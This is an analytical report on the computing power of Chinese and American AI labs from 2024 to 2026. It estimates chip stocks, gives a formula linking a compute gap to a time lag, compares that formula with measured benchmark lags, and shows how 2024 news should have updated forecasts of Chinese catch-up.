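The two companies would then have taken 48 per cent of the H20s delivered in 2024, a high but plausible share for China's largest buyers. Every 10 per cent of the order that was H100s instead of H20s would add about 20,000 H100e. The H100 share was probably close to zero, since the largest companies reportedly avoided smuggled chips.

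Both companies also had older chips, but nobody has published a reliable count. If one of them held half of all the H800s and A800s ever sold to China, which is a generous upper estimate, its stock would be 58,000 + 19,000 + 34,500, or about 112,000 H100e, a sixth of the national total. They can't both have held half, because Alibaba and Baidu bought these chips too.

Rented chips could change this estimate more than anything else. ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States, and a cloud provider of Oracle's size can offer thousands of H100s on one network. So the largest cluster any Chinese company could train on in 2024 may have been outside China.

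### Did Tencent train a large model on H20s?

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in early November 2024. Later that month, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained it on H20s and that this showed hardware controls were futile.

Gupta and colleagues' main evidence is a statement in the documentation that Tencent published with the model. They also examined the training scripts, which use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a form of networking that Nvidia limits to data-centre chips. This rules out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H800. The evidence that Tencent used H20s therefore depends on Tencent's statement.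 The scripts Tencent released may also differ from the ones it used to train the model.

The claim is still quite plausible. A training run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take about 18 million H20-hours at the same efficiency, so 10,000 H20s could finish it in about 74 days. That is less than 5 per cent of the chips Tencent acquired in 2024.

Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe the H20 as offering three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its peak computing speed is 15 per cent of the H100's. If three-quarters were right, the H20s delivered in 2024 would equal about 720,000 H100s, more than the estimate for all the AI chips in China. They also compare Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, so the comparison shows that H20s can train a good model but not that they can train one at the frontier.

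### What the American companies had

OpenAI is the best comparison for a Chinese lab because the estimate for it counts the chips it uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own figures for electrical power, which it had not yet published in 2024.

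Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024. This figure can't be added to OpenAI's total, because OpenAI rented much of its capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft also didn't use all of these chips for its own models, since it rented many of them to other customers.

In January 2024 Meta set a goal of having 600,000 H100e by the end of the year. Meta never confirmed reaching it, according to Epoch AI, but Omdia's figures suggest that it came close. *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, which reposts those figures, lists 224,000 Nvidia chips and 173,000 AMD chips for Meta in 2024. The AMD chips are about 1.3 times as fast as an H100, so the year's purchases come to roughly 450,000 H100e. Meta had reportedly bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023, which would bring the total to about 600,000. Meta used much of this computing power to choose posts and advertisements for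 its users rather than for language models.

xAI had fewer chips but kept them together. Its first cluster in Memphis had 100,000, and Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* gives Omdia's estimate of 200,000 for xAI and Tesla combined. Patel and colleagues describe xAI as the only AI lab with all of its chips in one location. Other American labs also had to spread their chips over several sites, so OpenAI's 386,000 H100e was not a single cluster either.

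### Which comparisons are fair

| What is compared | American | Chinese | Ratio | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips acquired in 2024, by number | Microsoft: 485,000 | ByteDance: 230,000 | 2 to 1 | No, the chips differ |
| The same chips in H100e | Microsoft: 485,000 | ByteDance: 34,500 | 14 to 1 | Yes |
| The same chips in H100e | Meta: 224,000 | Tencent: 34,500 | 6 to 1 | Yes, but leaves out Meta's AMD chips |
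| Company's whole stock in H100e | Meta: 600,000 (planned) | ByteDance or Tencent: at most about 112,000 | At least 5 to 1 | Roughly, without rented chips |
| H100e a lab could use at the end of 2024 | OpenAI: 386,000 | DeepSeek: 28,000 | 14 to 1 | Roughly |
| Chip-hours for one model | Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million | V3: 2.788 million | 11 to 1 | Yes |
| Chips in one cluster | xAI: 100,000 | V3: 2,048 | 49 to 1 | No |

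The last row compares everything xAI had installed with what DeepSeek used for one run. The row above is a fairer comparison because each figure is for a single model and the H800 computes as fast as the H100. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the Llama figure. The 11-to-1 ratio compares the size of the runs, not model quality, since V3 performed about as well as Llama or better.

OpenAI and DeepSeek are the most useful pair to compare when judging a frontier threat, but OpenAI's 14-to-1 advantage in computing power partly reflects its much larger number of users. Epoch AI thinks more than half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2024. Half of its total would be 193,000 H100e, about seven times DeepSeek's entire fleet. If DeepSeek never received the H20s or never had the H100s, the gap was wider.

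These ratios assume that Chinese companies kept their chips to themselves. If the government had collected every H800 Nvidia legally sold to China, it could have built one cluster of about 116,000 chips, slightly larger than xAI's first. There was no sign of such a plan in 2024. Officials were refusing energy permits for most new data centres and trying to get cloud companies to rent the idle chips in data centres local governments had already built.

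## How to turn a compute gap into a lag in time

A lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute (the operations used to train a model) should be a little under a year behind if both labs keep improving at recent rates. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and several estimates for 2026 are as low as four or five months. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how far behind Chinese labs are, but they have done better than you would expect from their chips alone.

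### The formula

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's training compute, and both multiply theirs by g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own compute has grown R-fold:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

With R = 10 and g = 4.5, that is 2.30 ÷ 1.50 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months.

This leaves out progress in methods. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of a each year, and both labs know the new methods, then

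lag in years = ln R ÷ ln(g × a)

With a = 3, the lag falls to 2.30 ÷ 2.60 = 0.88 years, or about 11 months.

If both grow at the same rate, the follower stays 11 months behind indefinitely.

The best current figure for g is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. Spending figures imply similar growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 49 per cent more performance every year, their compute is growing by factors of about 6 and 4.5 a year, though some of it serves users.

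CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3 for a, which is the less certain input. With R = 10 and g = 5, the lag is about 12 months if a is 2, 10 months if it is 3, and 8 months if it is 6. Varying g from 4 to 6 changes the lag by less than two months.

This table uses g = 5 and a = 3. In the last column, the follower gets no additional compute and has to rely on better methods:

| Leader's advantage (R) | Both grow, same methods as today | Both grow, methods improve | Follower's compute stays fixed, methods improve |
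|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 30 | 25 months | 15 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 20 months | 50 months |

The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so doubling R adds only about three months when both sides are growing. The twofold range for China's chip stock at the end of 2024, 500,000 to 1 million H100e, therefore changes the lag by only about three months. Whether the follower can keep adding chips matters much more. With a tenfold gap, the lag would lengthen from 10 months to 25 if the follower stopped adding chips completely.

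A follower whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's also falls further behind. If the follower's compute grows 3 times a year and the leader's grows 5 times, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs nearly 13 months to reach the leader's present level. Meanwhile the gap keeps widening, which adds nearly three months to the lag each year.

Growth could also slow for everyone. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, g would be about 3.6 and a tenfold gap would mean a lag of nearly 12 months. The top labs have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI points out can't continue forever. If g fell to 2.5, the rate at which sales of AI computing power currently multiply each year, the lag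 would be 14 months. The follower would be no further behind in capability, but would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

### Testing the formula on the models of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 2.7 × 10²⁵, though it labels the Claude figure speculative. Meta and Alibaba published the number of weights and training tokens for two other large 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B. Multiplying weights by tokens and then by six, as for V3, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama and 7.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen.

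| American model | Chinese model | R | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.9 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.9 | 9 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 11 months |

OpenAI and Google did not publish the compute behind their 2024 models, so the largest American run may have been bigger than Llama's.

To measure the actual lag, Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds when an American model first reached about the same score. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14 months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The lag seems to have been shortest in January 2025, with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that scored 139. OpenAI's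 o1-mini had scored 137 four months earlier.

The formula's estimate for 2024 is thus about right or a few months too long, depending on which models one compares. It does much worse for 2025. In July of that year, xAI released Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that took about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Under the formula, this gap of about 100 to 1 should have put Alibaba 21 months behind. But on Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's model was about level with the one Google had released less than four months earlier.

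Part of the problem is that Grok 4 was a poor guide to what the leaders could do with their compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with an estimated eighth of the compute, so a single enormous training run is weak evidence of a long lead. Using GPT-5 as the leader gives R = 14 and an estimated lag of nearly 12 months, which is still about three times too long.

### The lag in 2026

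The estimates for 2026 vary with the choice of tests. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, but on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44 per cent against 60 on CAISI's private programming test.

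In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of the American lead. The blogger scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks included nothing on cybersecurity and little mathematics. A preliminary ECI score put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, while another popular index, weighted towards coding and office-style tasks, put the gap at less than two months.

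In cybersecurity, K3 was clearly weaker than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for those models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 cases.

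Other recent estimates are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most leading Chinese models. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, as does a Mozilla report described in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

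A gap in scores is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, but that gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. The conversion is uncertain even on the ECI. The average gap for open-weight models is 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, which would make the lag seven months rather than four. The frontier probably rose faster than usual in early 2026.

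About five months is a fair summary of the lag in general capability after K3, though the lag is longer on tests that a developer can't prepare for. Nearly all these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The formula instead estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two lags differ if the leader is pulling away. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, which would be a lag from April 2026 to around March 2027.

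### Why followers do better than the formula

One more term can represent a follower that gets more out of each operation. If it is e times as efficient as the leader, the lag becomes

lag in years = ln(R ÷ e) ÷ ln(g × a)

A seven-month lag corresponds to an R ÷ e of about 5, and a four-month lag to about 2.5. OpenAI had roughly 14 times DeepSeek's computing power at the end of 2024, so DeepSeek would have needed an e of about 3 to be seven months behind and nearly 6 to be four months behind.

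Skilled engineering could provide some of that. A follower also runs fewer failed experiments, because the leader's products and papers have shown which ideas work. CSIS found that some of DeepSeek's innovations were new and that American companies had already discovered others but kept them private. So DeepSeek did more than copy, although knowing that a model like o1 was possible helped it.

Chinese labs can also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It is hard to say how much this helps, but some evidence appeared in November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed the planned date for its next flagship model partly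 because of those safeguards. One delayed model is thin evidence, and Z.AI's access to chips was also changing that month.

Distillation makes the measured lag a poor guide to what Chinese labs could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability Chinese labs develop themselves from what they get from American models, smuggled chips and other American sources. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on copying would slow down too, because it would have less to copy. For the same reason, e should shrink as a follower approaches the frontier, so it can keep a lab close behind without ever putting it in front.

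### Why the lead can be larger than the months suggest

The formula assumes that both labs get every improvement in methods immediately. If the leader keeps its methods secret and the follower gets them six months late, a tenfold compute gap means a lag of nearly 13 months instead of 10. A lab with few chips can also test fewer ideas of its own. Epoch AI says such "compute-poor" labs struggle with experiments, larger models and serving many users, among other things. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

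Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it needs so much inference. It has also made the same lag in months represent a larger difference in capability. Epoch AI found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A seven-month lag is 3.5 points on the ECI at 6 points a year, the typical rate for models without reasoning, and about 8 points at 14 points a year.

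Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run, or how fast. Two labs with equally good models are in very different positions if one can serve ten times as many users or run ten times as many AI agents. The comparisons generally use public release dates, but Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, so measuring from the launch probably understates Anthropic's lead.

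### How far compute decides the race

After DeepSeek's success, many commentators concluded that clever engineering could replace chips and that export controls had failed. Their argument has some support, because CSIS regards DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models as broadly comparable, and V3 used about an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CSIS responds that DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with earlier trends, but if efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of only 1.7 over the six months between the two models. V3 was therefore well ahead of that trend, unless the speculative figure for Claude's compute is several times too high.

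Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence, in either DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2, that Chinese labs are generally more efficient than American ones. One comparison in Epoch AI's data favours China. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3 came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and used almost the same compute, but Qwen3 scored 145 and gpt-oss-120b scored 140. However, OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

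Lennart Heim of RAND had answered the general argument before DeepSeek was famous, in a 2023 paper with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown. The paper argued that better efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but also lets those with the most compute reach a higher one, so the largest investors should still be the first to discover new capabilities. Amodei makes a similar point in a passage that CSIS quotes, saying that companies spend their efficiency savings on training smarter models. In the formula, a applies to both sides, so it shortens the lag but never closes it. DeepSeek also published its methods, which let American labs adopt them. Heim later put more weight on deployment, arguing that Chinese models might match American ones while American companies could still run far more copies.

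Epoch AI takes a middle position. It argued in July 2025 that weaker hardware "doesn't prevent" Chinese developers from training frontier models but makes it much more expensive, which puts them at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Figures in its *Geopolitics of AI* support this. About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they will find it harder to pay for fivefold annual growth.

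The evidence fits the views of Heim and Epoch AI better than the claim that chips no longer matter. Efficiency can explain why Chinese labs have stayed so close. But they never led in Epoch AI's data from 2023 to the end of 2025, and they still want more chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

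### A practical rule

These thresholds assume that the follower can keep adding compute at about the leader's pace:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag from the formula | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 to 1 | Under 5 months | A possible leader, since better engineering could close the gap |
| 3 to 1 up to about 15 to 1 | 5 to 12 months | A close follower |
| 15 to 1 up to 100 to 1 | 12 to 20 months | A follower that stays close only with outside help, such as distillation |
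| Over 100 to 1 | Over 20 months | Out of the race to lead |

The ratio should compare the compute that the leading labs on each side can use for training and research, not national totals. It should also hold across several labs for a year or two, because a single pair like Grok 4 and Qwen3 can be badly misleading. If the follower's supply of new compute stops, even a 10-to-1 gap belongs in the bottom row of the table. A lab too far behind to compete for the lead can still be dangerous, since at 100 to 1 it would have today's best capabilities in less than two years.

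## Whether the evidence available in 2024 should have raised or lowered the perceived threat

The 2024 chip news from China and the United States gave little reason to worry more about a Chinese lab catching up by 2026. H20 sales, smuggling and Huawei's output all pointed to a stronger China, but American companies were adding far more computing power, and much of China's was weak or idle. Confidence that China would soon make competitive chips on its own should have fallen slightly. The strongest reason for more concern was the release of the DeepSeek-V3 model in the last week of December, rather than any evidence about chip supply.

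### When a report should change a belief

A report should raise belief in a claim only if the report is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The claims here are (a) that a Chinese lab matches the best US model within about two years, (b) that China stays behind only while export controls hold, and (c) that China builds its own chip industry and overtakes the United States in the long run.

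News that people already expect should barely change their beliefs. Suppose a lab leader is 99 per cent sure of seeing reports of smuggling if (a) is true, and 95 per cent sure if it is false. Seeing the reports then multiplies the odds of (a) by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a belief of 20 per cent to just under 21 per cent.

A leader who was less sure might have put those chances at 90 and 60 per cent. The reports would then multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the belief from 20 to 27 per cent. But if no reports had appeared, the same leader should have lowered it to about 6 per cent:

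(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.059

Anyone who grew more worried when newspapers found chip smugglers should have been ready to worry much less if the newspapers had found none. A leader who would have attributed a lack of reports to good concealment can't count the actual reports as evidence of a greater threat.

### What became public during 2024

Nvidia's May results could support either view. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that data-centre revenue from China was "down significantly" from before the October 2023 rules, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times (2024) reprinted in July. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue had fallen from 22 to 9 per cent in a year. But Nvidia was growing so fast that its sales to China still rose by more than half, to $2.5 billion. For (a), the falling share matters more, because a Chinese lab has to keep up with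 American labs that are also growing.

In September, Chinese regulators reportedly steered AI companies away from the H20 (Bloomberg, cited in Meyer (2024), *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). That would reduce Chinese labs' computing power in the short term but bring Huawei customers. A month later, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next model on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s (Sherwood News, *Zuckerberg*). That one cluster had about the same computing speed as all 700,000 H20s in Caijing's count for the year.

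In the list below, "up" means the item was more likely to appear if the claim is true. The directions are judgements. Smuggling is "unclear" for (b) because its meaning depends on whether China then catches up.

| 2024 | What became public | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | iFlytek releases the first language model reportedly trained only on Chinese hardware | – | Down | Up |
| Early 2024 | First reports of idle computing centres in China | Down | Down | – |
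| May | DeepSeek releases V2, a cheap model with a new design | Up | Down | – |
| May | Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China is well below its earlier level | Down | Up | – |
| July | SemiAnalysis forecasts sales of more than 1 million H20s | Up | Unclear | – |
| July | SemiAnalysis forecasts sales of about 550,000 Ascend 910Bs | Up | Down | Up |
| July | The Wall Street Journal finds more than 70 sellers of restricted chips | Up | Unclear | – |
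| July | DeepSeek's founder says that chip bans are his problem | Down | Up | – |
| August | Reporters describe smuggled orders of 2,000 chips and more | Up | Unclear | – |
| August | Reuters finds Chinese organisations renting US chips | Up | Unclear | – |
| September | A100 servers rent for less in China than in the United States | Unclear | Down | – |
| September | Huawei's own staff call its AI software unstable | Down | Up | Down |
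| September | Beijing steers companies away from the H20 | Down | – | Up |
| October | TechInsights finds a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B | – | Up | Down |
| October | Meta is training on more than 100,000 H100s | Down | – | Down |
| November | Tencent releases a large model that it says it trained on H20s | Up | Down | – |
| November | Caijing and TMTPost describe idle and scattered chips | Down | Down | Down |
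| November | Reuters puts the 910C's yield at about 20 per cent | – | Up | Down |
| Late 2024 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guesses that DeepSeek has 50,000 Hopper chips | Up | Unclear | – |
| December | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory | – | – | Down |
| December | Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips, and ByteDance and Tencent 230,000 each | Down | – | – |
| December | DeepSeek publishes V3, trained on 2,048 H800s | Up | Down | – |

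For (a), nine items point up and eight point down, but the tally means little because the items differ a lot in strength and several share a source.

For (c), the TSMC die matters most because it weakened earlier evidence that Chinese factories could make AI chips in volume. A forecast of 550,000 Ascends looked like good evidence of this in July, but much weaker evidence after October. Huawei's memory was foreign too. A Huawei representative told Caijing in September that the Ascend 910 series relied on memory from SK Hynix, and ChinaTalk quotes the magazine as finding no effective and reliable Chinese alternative.

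### What came out too late to count

These items can help us judge whether leaders were right, but not whether their beliefs were reasonable in December 2024:

- January 2025: DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and SemiAnalysis's breakdown of DeepSeek's chips.
- Early 2025: the count of more than 2 million TSMC dies in Huawei's hands.
- April 2025: the finding in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and that xAI's had reached 200,000 chips.
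- May 2025: Nvidia's own figure for H20 revenue.
- June 2025 and April 2026: the two main estimates of smuggling in 2024.
- September 2026: trade data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.
- October 2026: an estimate, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that the best open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.
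- November 2026: an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

Hindsight would move (a) in both directions. Smuggling and Huawei's stockpile turned out to be larger than the public evidence suggested, but so did American growth.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab leader began 2024 giving (a) a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 0.25. All the likelihood ratios in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the method works:

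| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| H20 sales | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Smuggling | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Huawei's output | 1.5 | 0.675 | 40% |
| Growth of US clusters | 0.4 | 0.27 | 21% |

The H20 has the lowest ratio of the three Chinese items because Nvidia sold it openly and it is weak at training. The ratio of 0.4 for American growth means that growth on this scale was two and a half times as likely if (a) is false as if (a) is true.

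Without the last row, the leader ends the year at 40 per cent. Each earlier step was reasonable, but the leader has doubled the estimate by watching only the rival. This mistake is easy to make because the Chinese news came in exposés about smugglers and secret dies, while the American news came mostly in earnings calls.

The ratio of 1.5 for Huawei looks generous to (a), since so few labs had trained important models on Ascends. Lowering it to 1.1 gives a final figure of about 17 per cent. Changing only the ratio for American growth, from 0.4 to 0.7, gives 32 per cent.

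The 0.4 in the last row may be too low. The heads of American labs knew their own construction plans, so their 20 per cent may already have included the growth of US clusters, in which case the ratio should be near 1. But the same reasoning applies to China's growth. In January 2024 it was already clear that Nvidia was about to sell the H20 in China and that Huawei was selling Ascends, so only the amount by which sales beat expectations was new evidence. A leader gets to 40 per cent by counting China's growth as new evidence but not America's.

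### Reports that share a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose a reader in August 2024 gave a ratio of 1.5 to each of four items on smuggling: the Wall Street Journal article, the New York Times article, the C4ADS announcement and The Information's interviews. The reader's belief in (a) would rise from 20 per cent to 27, 36, 46 and then 56.

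But C4ADS published its announcement to support the Times article, so once the article was out, the announcement was certain to follow whether or not (a) was true, and its ratio is 1. The Times and The Information did their own interviews and found larger orders than the Journal had, so their ratios should be above 1. But all three were describing the same trade, so it is safer to treat smuggling as a single item, as the worked example does.

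The same problem affects the chip counts. SemiAnalysis produced the July forecasts of H20 and Ascend sales, as well as the guess about DeepSeek's 50,000 chips. Fortune (2024) repeated the H20 figure later that month. Three items in the list therefore depend on one company's sources, and if it tended to overcount Chinese chips, all three would be too high. According to ChinaTalk, Caijing found that most Chinese industry insiders did not believe the two sales forecasts. The forecasts turned out to be fairly close, but a reader in 2024 couldn't have known that.

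Several reports can also repeat a single article. The Financial Times reported in September that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China, compared with $10 in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* both retold it. Wccftech included one founder's guess that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, and seeing that guess in more than one place added no evidence for it.

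### The case for more concern

One reason for more concern is that the first controls worked badly. According to CSIS, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing electrical fuses on A100s, which slowed the links between chips but didn't reduce their processing power. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017. Former officials said it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that the controls had failed, but the government didn't correct them until October 2023. In the twelve months before the correction, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

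Smuggling then replaced legal sales. CSIS writes that eight smuggling networks had each shown The Information's reporters evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, that would be at least 16,000 chips, compared with 9,200 in the three orders the press described in detail. Reporters could only have seen part of the trade, so the true number was probably higher.

A lab also needs only a small part of the national stock. ChinaTalk concluded from Caijing's figures that China added enough chips in 2024 to build, in theory, several clusters of 100,000 chips. V3 then showed how much a skilled lab could do with 2,048. If V3 was twice as likely to appear with (a) true as with (a) false, which is again an assumption, its appearance would raise the 21 per cent in the worked example to 35 per cent.

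The point about V3 is the strongest of these. The 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Ascends together equal about 207,000 H100e, so the "several clusters" would be two clusters of 100,000 H100e, and only if every chip went into them. The H800 loophole was already well known in 2024, so anyone who had followed the 2023 rules should have included those chips in their starting estimate.

### The case for less concern

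Those who saw a weaker China could point to a growing gap in computing power. Confino reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in December 2024 that the company was no longer short of chips, only of electricity. Chinese companies still couldn't legally buy an H100 then.

Many of the chips China did have were held by organisations that made little use of them. TMTPost considered 40 to 60 per cent a reasonable utilisation rate for a public cloud, but estimated that privately held computing resources generally ran at no more than 5 per cent. The big Chinese companies also behaved as followers would. Caijing reported that they had slowed their training after getting close to GPT-4, partly because the next generation of models to catch up with had not yet appeared.

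People close to the trade also described a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said his company's problem was the chip bans. The Financial Times wrote in July that a lack of chips had made ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba less able to compete with American companies. Even Swanson and Fu, whose article exposed the smuggling, wrote that the bans had made AI development harder and more expensive for China.

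In July 2025, Epoch AI argued that China was not about to leap ahead in computing power, noting that its Ascend chips were spread across many developers and often defective. An article in The Wire China went further, arguing that China "is not presently racing towards AGI", meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

This case is good, but its two main parts are less consistent than they seem. Idle chips and complaints of a shortage are both evidence against (a), but they have opposite implications for (b). If chips are idle, something other than export controls may be holding Chinese labs back. The two are compatible only if the idle chips were the poor ones, which is roughly what Caijing and TMTPost found. Labs could also use the idle chips later. Some Chinese engineers expected the surplus to last only until mid-2025, which would leave labs well over a year to use those chips before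 the deadline in (a).

### The case for no change

One could also argue that the evidence was too vague to change anyone's mind. The public ranges for smuggling and for Huawei's output were wide. Even a perfect count would not have settled most of the disagreement about (a), because doubling the national stock of chips changes the expected lag by only about three months.

Critics of talk of an AI race thought people were drawing strong conclusions from little evidence. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". An online summary of the piece compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was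 ahead in long-range missiles although it was behind. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, had argued in August that AI labs and their investors increasingly described AI as a winner-take-all contest, and that this would push China into a race.

These critics were right that a commission's recommendation is not evidence about China unless its members know something the public doesn't. But their argument is mostly about what the Chinese government intended, and (a) could come true without a national plan, through a company like DeepSeek, which was a hedge fund's side project.

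Although the estimates had wide ranges, the public evidence available in 2024 was enough to reject the 2023 estimate that smugglers moved only hundreds of chips a year. It also ruled out the idea that China was anywhere near parity, since China's share of the world's computing power was somewhere between 7 and 13 per cent on any reasonable reading. The evidence should have changed a leader's view a lot if they believed either of those things, but very little if they already thought that China had about a tenth of the world's AI chips.

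### Amodei's essay of January 2025

No lab leader published an argument based on China's chip counts in 2024. Amodei published one, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The essay is too late to count as evidence for 2024, but it shows how one leader reasoned from much the same facts.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, so he expected an equally good model to cost three or four times less by then. He judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two, which made a model eight times cheaper "totally normal". Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' training compute differ by almost exactly that ratio. If efficiency only triples each year, progress over the six months between their releases would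 explain much less of the gap. Amodei's explanation depends on his higher rate, the longer interval and the factor of two, which was his own judgement of a competitor's product.

He then cited reports, which he said might not be true, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US labs had. In a footnote, he corrected his statement in interviews that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's". The reported fleet was a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, but he thought this "doesn't change the situation much".

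For training, the reported mixture equals about 24,500 H100s, half of what he had first said. On that count, xAI's original cluster of 100,000 was about four times as large as DeepSeek's whole fleet, and OpenAI had around 14 times DeepSeek's computing power. H20s are much more useful for the reinforcement learning behind R1, so his comparison is fairer there.

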